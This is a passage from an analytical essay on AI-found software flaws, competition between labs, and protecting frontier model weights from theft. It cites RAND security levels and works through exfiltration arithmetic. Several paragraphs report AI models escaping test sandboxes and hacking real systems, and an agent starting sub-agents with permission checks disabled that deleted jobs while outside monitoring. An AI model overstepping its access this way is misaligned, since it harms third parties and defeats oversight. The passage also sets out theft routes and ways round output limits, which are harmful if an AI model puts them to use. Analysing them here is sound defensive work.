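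Lewis's ranking of who gains most from such models therefore seems right, but it is less reassuring than the article's tone suggests. There are many weaker groups, and they don't need to match an intelligence agency to do a lot of damage to schools, hospitals and small businesses.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, but so far they have been much better at finding flaws than repairing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

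| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside security firms | 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The final share will be higher because some reports were recent, but the gap between discovery and repair was still growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 findings and 421 patches on the same dashboard in September. By November, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 208 patches.

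Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found reasons to distrust the totals. Anthropic's separate public ledger listed only 202 fixed findings when the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Many of the unpatched flaws may therefore be less urgent than they appear.

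The main shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code are much faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

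Organisations had also become slower to install patches, even before the recent surge in AI-found flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of security breaches. The study found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi, whose company supplied some of the data, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders are working harder than ever but still falling behind.

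A heavier workload helps explain the drop. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If both figures refer to the same set of flaws, an organisation that had fixed 38 out of 100 would now fix 39 out of 150, leaving 111 open instead of 62.

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. They also mention suggestions that rushed patches contributed to outages at several large organisations that month. If so, some organisations may have good reason to test patches before installing them, even though the delay leaves them exposed.

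Attackers can also learn from the patches. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes software built to do this automatically. The print-management campaign began four days after the maker's security notice, and the attacker's agents compared the software before and after the fix. An organisation that took Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch would have been far too late.

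Some figures exaggerate how much faster attackers have become. IAPS cites a count in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. A flaw disclosed in early 2026 could appear in that count only if attackers had already used it, so the count leaves out flaws that will be exploited later. Mandiant's average time to exploitation was already negative in 2024, meaning attackers often struck before a patch existed, and installing patches faster does not prevent those attacks.

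Steve Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that institutions could absorb past leaks because each was a single shock, whereas AI capability keeps growing. The difference is real, but his forecast that today's defensive response will be eight times too slow in a year is unconvincing. It assumes that if model capability doubles every four months, the attackers' lead does too, but defenders can also use better models. Blank more plausibly expects small hospitals, water utilities and school districts to remain unpatched for years. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly.

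### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from leaked exploits and tools | Does it apply to model weights? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted insiders can steal files that outsiders can't reach | In full | Some staff need access to the weights |
| The owner may not discover a theft for months or years | In full | Copying leaves the original in place |
| Nobody can recall a stolen copy | In full | The thief can run the weights without the lab |
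| Old flaws remain useful against outdated systems | In full | A model can search for them at many organisations at once |
| Criminals quickly adopt tools that become public | In part | They would need costly hardware or someone to host the model |
| A leaked exploit mainly helps groups that can do the rest of the work | In part | A model can do some of that work, but not all |
| A tool loses value, which encourages its holder to resell it | In part | Newer models lower its value, but no patch does |
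| Police can disrupt a tool by taking down servers | In part | They could reach a criminal host but not a hostile state's data centre |
| A target can capture a tool when an attacker uses it | Not at all | The weights stay on the attacker's servers |
| A patch can make a leaked tool useless on updated systems | Not at all | The model can look for another flaw |

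## How competition between labs affects the risk of a leak

Nobody can patch a stolen model, so the risk depends heavily on how many labs have one worth stealing and how well each protects it. Competition affects both, because more organisations end up with the capability, and each has less time and money for security, has a reason to release or demonstrate its models early, and hires people from the others. The evidence for these effects varies greatly, and some of them also reduce the risk in some ways.

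### More labs that could lose a model

Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have a 5% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that no lab loses a model is 0.95^5, or 77%, so the chance that at least one does is about 23% in one year and about 54% over three years.

The risks are probably not independent, because labs rely on the same few cloud companies and chip makers, and one flaw could expose several labs. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own service. Some labs are also probably more secure than others. The table shows how much these two complications matter.

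| Yearly risk at each lab | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| Five labs at 5%, independent | 23% |
| Five labs at 5%, including a 2% chance of a shared failure that hits them all | 16% |
| Five labs at 5%, all from shared failures | 5% |
| Four labs at 5% and one at 20%, independent | 35% |
| Four labs at 1% and one at 20%, independent | 23% |

When labs share the same risks, a leak is less likely than if their risks were separate, but several models leak at once. For offensive capability, shared risks are probably better, since a thief who already has one frontier model gains much less from a second.

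In the last row, the total risk is the same as for five average labs, but almost all of it comes from one company. Perfect security at the four strong labs would lower the total only to 20%, while reducing the weak lab's risk to 5% would lower it to 9%. A policy that raises the minimum standard can therefore reduce the risk more than one that helps the best labs improve.

Attackers also choose their targets. A spy service that wants any frontier model will try the easiest lab, so a weak lab is at more risk than its security alone would suggest. But five labs may divide the attention that a single lab would attract, in which case each new lab adds less risk than one would calculate from the number of labs alone. A capability can also leak when only one organization holds it, as when the NSA lost EternalBlue while keeping it secret from everyone else.

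The number of labs with the capability has grown faster than Anthropic expected. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that a competitor would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

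### Less time and money for security

A lab pays the full cost of its security but bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the chance of a theft from 5% to 4%. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, roughly the estimated damage from NotPetya, the measure saves the lab an average of $20 million a year and everyone else $100 million. The measure is worth buying for society as a whole, but the lab would lose $30 million a year by paying for it.

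The lab would buy the security anyway if a theft would cost the company more than $5 billion. A theft could cost that much because the lab could also lose its lead. The size of that loss depends on the thief. A rival company, or a state that supports one, could use the weights to catch up and take customers. A ransomware gang would not compete with the lab, though it might do the public more harm. Competition also reduces the value of the lead, because a secret that rivals will match in a few months is worth less to protect.

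Labs may find it harder to spare time for security than money. Suppose two equally matched labs are racing to release a model, and the first to release wins a market worth $10 billion. Each can delay its model to improve security, which cuts its chance of a theft from 10% to 2%. If only one lab delays, its chance of being first falls from 50% to 30%. A theft would cost either lab $20 billion. The table gives one lab's expected gain after subtracting the expected cost of theft.

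| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays | $4.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Lab does not delay | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

The lab gains $400 million by not delaying, whatever its rival does. But if neither lab delays, each ends up with $3.0 billion instead of the $4.6 billion it would have had if both had delayed, and the chance of at least one theft rises from 4% to 19%. A lab would profit from delaying alone only if a theft cost it more than $25 billion, and that threshold rises with the size of the prize for being first.

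Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) analyses a more general race, in which any number of teams can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information about how capable each team is, which is a concern because much effort now goes into measuring and publishing that information. The model covers accidents caused by the winner's AI, but a theft from a lab in second place could also do a lot of harm, so extra teams probably matter more for leaks than they do in the model.

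People inside the industry describe similar pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition is driving a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real" (Amodei, 2026). In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a public letter saying that society may need the option to buy time, partly to "develop security measures" (quoted in Reece, 2026). These insiders are well placed to know, but neither the essay nor the letter shows how much any lab underspends on security.

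Security lapses are not proof of commercial pressure either. Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak in March revealed Mythos's existence before Anthropic had announced it, but this could have happened to a company with no rivals. The CIA had no commercial rivals when an employee copied its hacking tools from a badly run network.

Making labs pay for the harm they cause would bring their interests closer to the public's. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability is not enough without regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that labs' incentives would still not match the public interest (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability would be particularly hard to establish after a theft, because victims would have to show that their attacker used a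 stolen model and which lab it came from.

#### Anthropic's delay

The best evidence that a lab will slow down for security is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, though an earlier, partial pause followed unauthorised actions by Claude, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

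Besides delaying training, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause and the staff limits. Only the training delay gives the company more time to improve security before the weights exist. A model that Anthropic has trained but not released is still on its servers, where a thief could copy it.

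Anthropic gave up some development work when it delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model. It moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run frontier models to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible but hard to check.

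Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had paused the release of its next model, 11 days after the company went public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A single day's trading is weak evidence of how investors view such delays, but if customers and investors reward caution, a lab loses less by delaying than the race example assumes.

Amodei is not counting on that. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In the race example, such a rule would make both labs delay and leave both better off. But it would bind only labs within the government's reach, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind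 American ones.

### Reasons to release early

A lab that delays a release may lose customers, publicity and the chance to set the industry's standards. Each release gives more people access that they could misuse or resell. What each lab held back in its 2026 launches is a good test of how strong the pressure to release is.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | What the lab held back | What the public could use |
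|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, except for about 50 partners | Anthropic's older, weaker models |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | A version that refuses less and has some extra security skills | GPT-5.4, with safeguards |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | A version that refuses less | GPT-5.5, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A version with fewer safeguards | Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards |
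| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | A version specialised for security work | Google's ordinary Flash models |

There is little evidence that the second launch, OpenAI's, was a reaction to Anthropic's a week earlier. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the company's access scheme to February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI is also unlikely to have trained and tested a specialised model in seven days. It could have brought the announcement forward, but nothing on the public record shows that it did.

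More importantly, Anthropic kept back its most capable model, while OpenAI sold its ordinary model to everyone and kept back versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive and not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which had by then been on general release for two weeks. So less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a model with nearly the hacking ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release was publicly available, behind safeguards.

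This would be a clear case of a lab giving up caution to compete if OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had judged in April that they were good enough for its current models and probably for the next, more powerful ones. It also objected in principle to a company deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. A lab can reach that view without commercial pressure, although it also suits one that wants to sell widely.

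Anthropic's change of position is stronger evidence. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Fortune noted that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

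An innocent explanation is that Anthropic seems to have given up some precision in its safeguards. According to the June statement, the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes the company as saying it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Blocking too much is a reasonable way to release sooner. Still, it is hard to believe that the state of the art changed that much in a week, and "quickly" suggests that speed was one of the aims.

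In November the same company stopped releasing new frontier models because its classifiers were not good enough. A lab under pressure to release can therefore still stop, at least for a while. However, the pause did not cover the company's existing models, which were already on sale.

Google's launch fits neither pattern well. Google DeepMind (2026) restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start. But the model was built on Flash, Google's smaller, cheaper line, so the restriction shows little about what Google would do with its strongest model. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google published neither its selection criteria nor a general release date. Google later offered a successor to selected customers, agencies and security firms, according to its *Proactive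 cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

Labs can also give away information by demonstrating what a model can do. In April Anthropic wanted to convince people that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, most of them still unpatched. It published details of some flaws that already had patches, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. This protects the individual findings well but doesn't hide which company has a model worth stealing.

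### Staff who move between labs

Engineers who change jobs take what they know with them, including which training methods worked, how the old employer stored its weights and where its security was weak. The new employer may need less time to build a similar model as a result. A departing employee may also be tempted to take files. Some employees leave to start a competitor. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which is now also a leading lab.

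There is much less public evidence on this than on launches. It is hard to separate what a recruit brought from what the new employer would have worked out anyway, and labs have little reason to publicise thefts by former staff. An insider can also do harm without leaving. Peter Williams kept his job at Trenchant while he sold its exploits.

Recruitment can also spread good practice. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible policy, according to Amodei, who asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the policy "almost without fail". If strong security attracted recruits too, competition for staff would push labs to spend more on it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei is also describing the success of Amodei's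 own strategy, and gives no example that involves protecting model weights.

### Government demand

Governments want offensive capability, which gives labs a reason to develop it beyond selling software tools. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials. In June it said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic did not say in either statement that an agency uses the models to attack anyone.

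The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, citing a TechTimes report, says that Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for operations. Unnamed people described as familiar with the arrangement said the agency could use Mythos against networks in countries including China and Iran. This account is third-hand and gives no evidence that such an attack has taken place.

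If the report is right, more people would handle a version of the model adapted for offence, and the NSA, which has failed to store exploits safely before, would have more of them to protect. An agency might eventually want the weights on its own secure network, which would create another place to steal them from, although the report does not say that the NSA has a copy. The work could also make a leak less likely, because a government that depends on a lab's model has a strong reason to help protect it and knows more about foreign spies than any company does.

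Officials have sometimes slowed the spread of access. The White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios relayed in May. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models and later restored them.

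Rivalry between countries has sometimes weakened the checks on AI labs. An American executive order of 2 June asks labs to submit frontier models for government security testing up to 30 days before release. The draft had allowed 90 days, but The Next Web reports that the White House withdrew it over fears of losing ground to China. The testing is voluntary, and the government cannot use the order to block a release. The White House's reasoning was the same as that of a lab racing a rival.

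### Harm without a leak

Competition can also cause harm while every model stays under its owner's control. For example, OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face (Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). No thief, insider or dishonest customer was involved. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal tests that summer, and that some hacked real systems while pursuing a task.

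As with thefts, these accidents become more likely as the number of labs grows, because every lab has to test its strongest models before it knows how dangerous they are. A lab in a hurry may also spend less time making sure that its test environment is sealed. Protecting the weights from thieves would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack came from models that OpenAI was running itself.

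## Protecting model weights from theft

A lab cannot recall stolen weights, so it has to stop a thief before the files leave. That would be difficult even if the lab kept a single copy in a vault, and a commercial lab keeps many copies, most of them on machines that answer requests from the internet.

### Where the weights are and who can reach them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public study of the problem, draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. It covers five settings in which a lab must protect a model. During training, thousands of chips hold parts of the weights, and the lab regularly saves copies in case the run fails. Researchers make further copies to test and adjust. Employees use finished models in their own work, often before customers can. The public service runs on groups of servers in many places,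 and each group has its own copy. Some labs also let another organisation run a model on its own equipment.

If a model with 5 trillion parameters needs 40 chips, as in the earlier cost estimate, a service with 100,000 chips would hold 2,500 copies of the weights in memory at once.

Far fewer people need access to a model's weights than use the model. Most researchers can test a model, or even train it further, through software that doesn't expose the weights. But storage administrators and the engineers who write the code that loads the weights can often access them directly. When a lab rents its computers, the cloud company controls the building and the machines, so its technicians can physically access the hardware that holds the weights. Suppliers whose software runs on the same servers may also be able to access them.

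AI agents with access to a lab's systems are a newer kind of insider risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is summarizes the company's report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company discovered the problem only because of the deletion. An agent that had only copied files would have been much harder to notice.

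### Attack routes and security levels

RAND lists, in nine classes, 38 methods of stealing weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

| Class of route | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a zero-day on a lab's server |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks who is logging in |
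| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping on equipment |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | Compromising a vendor the lab relies on |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

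Strong protection against one class of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Even if a lab encrypts its main storage perfectly, an attacker could steal the model from a forgotten copy on a research server.

RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a lab's defences could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

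| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, fairly frequent updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
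| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output enforced by hardware, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access, eight independent layers |

Layers of defence matter because a lab should expect some of them to fail. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6%, and eight 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. A senior administrator with access to several of them, for example, would face far fewer obstacles.

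SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into the attack. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, whereas SL5 is meant to stop the handful they consider most important. Stealing a frontier model could well be one of that handful.

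The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them by measuring how often labs at each level have their weights stolen. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The main defences and what they cost

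The cheapest improvement is usually to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Researchers can no longer open the file to try out an idea, and may have to wait for someone to extend the software. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software reduces the conflict between security and research because it lets more people do their work without direct access.

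Labs can also require two people to approve sensitive access. A dishonest employee then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. However, urgent repairs may have to wait for the second person, and busy staff may approve requests without reading them. The second approver must also be free to refuse, and a subordinate of Peter Williams at Trenchant might not have been free to refuse him.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the way between machines, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the chip that the computer's owner cannot read, so a dishonest technician at a cloud company would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though the technology was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. However, the lab can use only chips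 that support it, and its engineers may find faults harder to diagnose. Confidential computing also does not help if an attacker takes control of the approved software inside the protected area.

Vetting becomes more intrusive at the higher levels. SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity and checks on investors, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most sensitive secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that stopping highly capable states from stealing research secrets other than weights could require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Labs recruit from a small international pool of researchers, many of whom could join a competitor with looser rules. Vetting also misses people who become a risk later, as Williams did.

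Isolation is the most expensive defence. At SL5, a lab keeps all weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the lost productivity, though it had not put the same effort into physical security. Its safety roadmap gives no figure for the loss, which other labs would most need to know before trying isolation.

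### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of model weights helps defenders, because larger files take longer to steal. The EternalBlue exploit was small enough to email, but copying one terabyte of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about two hours. If the lab limits outgoing data to ten megabits per second, the same copy would take about nine days.

The extra time helps only if someone might notice the theft. The table shows a thief's chance of finishing undetected if the lab has a 20% or 2% chance of noticing the copying each day.

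| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Undetected, 20% daily chance of notice | Undetected, 2% daily chance of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 98% | Over 99% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 81% | 98% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 13% | 83% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under 0.1% | 15% |

The ten-megabit-per-second limit helps a lab with good monitoring a great deal, but a thief still succeeds 83% of the time against a lab with poor monitoring. A larger model also helps the defender, because transferring five terabytes at that speed would take 46 days.

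Such a limit can leave enough capacity for ordinary text. A token takes up about four bytes, so ten megabits per second can carry roughly 310,000 tokens a second, enough for about 6,000 users to receive 50 tokens a second each. Images and video need far more capacity. But a service with a million users at once would need 160 such connections for text alone, and an intruder who controlled all of them could steal the weights in 83 minutes by sending a different part through each. A popular service therefore has to look for small leaks across many servers as well as large leaks from a single server.

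This may be partly why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect customers, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views could be right about different systems, since it is easier to limit output from a research cluster that normally sends out almost nothing than from a worldwide service.

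The limit does not stop a thief who avoids the network. Williams carried Trenchant's exploits out on a portable drive, and a similar drive can hold a terabyte or more. The limit also fails if a partner has a copy that it does not cover, or if an intruder with administrator rights can raise it. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit so that such an intruder cannot change it. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could also compress the weights, and halving their size would halve the time needed to transfer them.

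Protecting model weights does not protect smaller secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal a valuable training method. A rival with enough computing power could use such methods to train a similar model without stealing the weights.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems.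 Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable. Outside reviewers can miss defences that a company keeps secret, but they can also miss weaknesses, so the true security level could be higher or lower than they estimate. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 also matters, because SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and a lab below it cannot be confident of stopping either.

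However, Anthropic does not really disagree with the reviewers about states. Its August 2026 risk report covers theft by criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, as ai.rud.is describes. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop them. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is probably better evidence than the leaked reviews.

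The same report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a rule that privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. Most of them closely match measures on RAND's list. But Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of the ten controls, without showing which six. The redactions are sensible because the caveats could help an attacker, but they prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

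Anthropic calls its current standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company called this a minor revision. The standard still covered "basic" insider risk, which Anthropic defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process weights, so it would not have covered an employee in Williams's position. When it activated the standard, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

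Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate much of AI research. Anthropic will not commit to this alone, because it thinks that rivals with weaker protections would then determine the pace of AI development. The policy has no separate threshold for offensive hacking, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers without triggering the recommendation, even though hacking ability is one of the main reasons a criminal or a spy service would want to steal it.

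Other labs' published commitments in 2025 were mostly no stronger. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who did not work for a state. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gave it wide discretion. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that greatly help cyberattackers, and SL4 only for those that can automate AI research. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model it rated "Critical" until it had specified security controls to match. It has since given GPT-6 Astra that rating, but if the reviewers are right, OpenAI's security still would not stop a capable state.

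#### Attackers who improve faster than the defences

RAND based its security levels on what different attackers could do in 2024. It assumed that only well-resourced states had access to large numbers of zero-days, which was one reason it required four layers of security at SL4. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now find zero-days themselves. A criminal group with a strong enough model might therefore get past a lab's defences that would have stopped it two years earlier.

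CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. The break-in shows that a few skilled people can get through a frontier lab's outer defences with an AI model that anyone can pay to use. Copying a company's weights takes much more than access to part of its systems, so the break-in does not prove that OpenAI's models could have been stolen.

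Anthropic's August report gives two other reasons why theft will become harder to prevent. The company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, so attackers have more places to try. Its stricter checks on customers and measures against distillation are also closing off other ways to get at its models' abilities, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. A lab that restricts access without improving the security of its weights may therefore push its most determined attackers towards theft.

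### Known thefts, and what the lack of them shows

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, though two leaks came fairly close. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In both cases the weights leaked through people outside the company who had received them legitimately, so better protection of the lab's own servers would not have helped.

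Thieves have also taken related secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and read employees' conversations about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach more than a year later, from the New York Times.

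A more recent incident involved access to a model rather than its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. The company had not noticed the unauthorised use of a model it considered too dangerous to release, so it might also be slow to notice a better-hidden theft of weights.

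The lack of confirmed thefts is much better evidence that criminals haven't stolen model weights than that spies haven't. A gang that stole a frontier model would probably sell access to it or use it against many victims, and someone would be likely to notice, whereas a spy service would keep quiet. Many of the security officials RAND interviewed said the public had never heard about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of. Even the CIA learned only from WikiLeaks that its own hacking tools had been stolen.

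Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a criminal group has stolen a frontier model, and an 80% chance that the public would know if it had. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate to about 8%. If the reader also starts at 30% for a state, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the public would know, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The starting figures are invented, but hearing of no theft should not reassure anyone much about states unless they think state thefts usually become public.

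### Whether a commercial lab can reach SL4 or SL5

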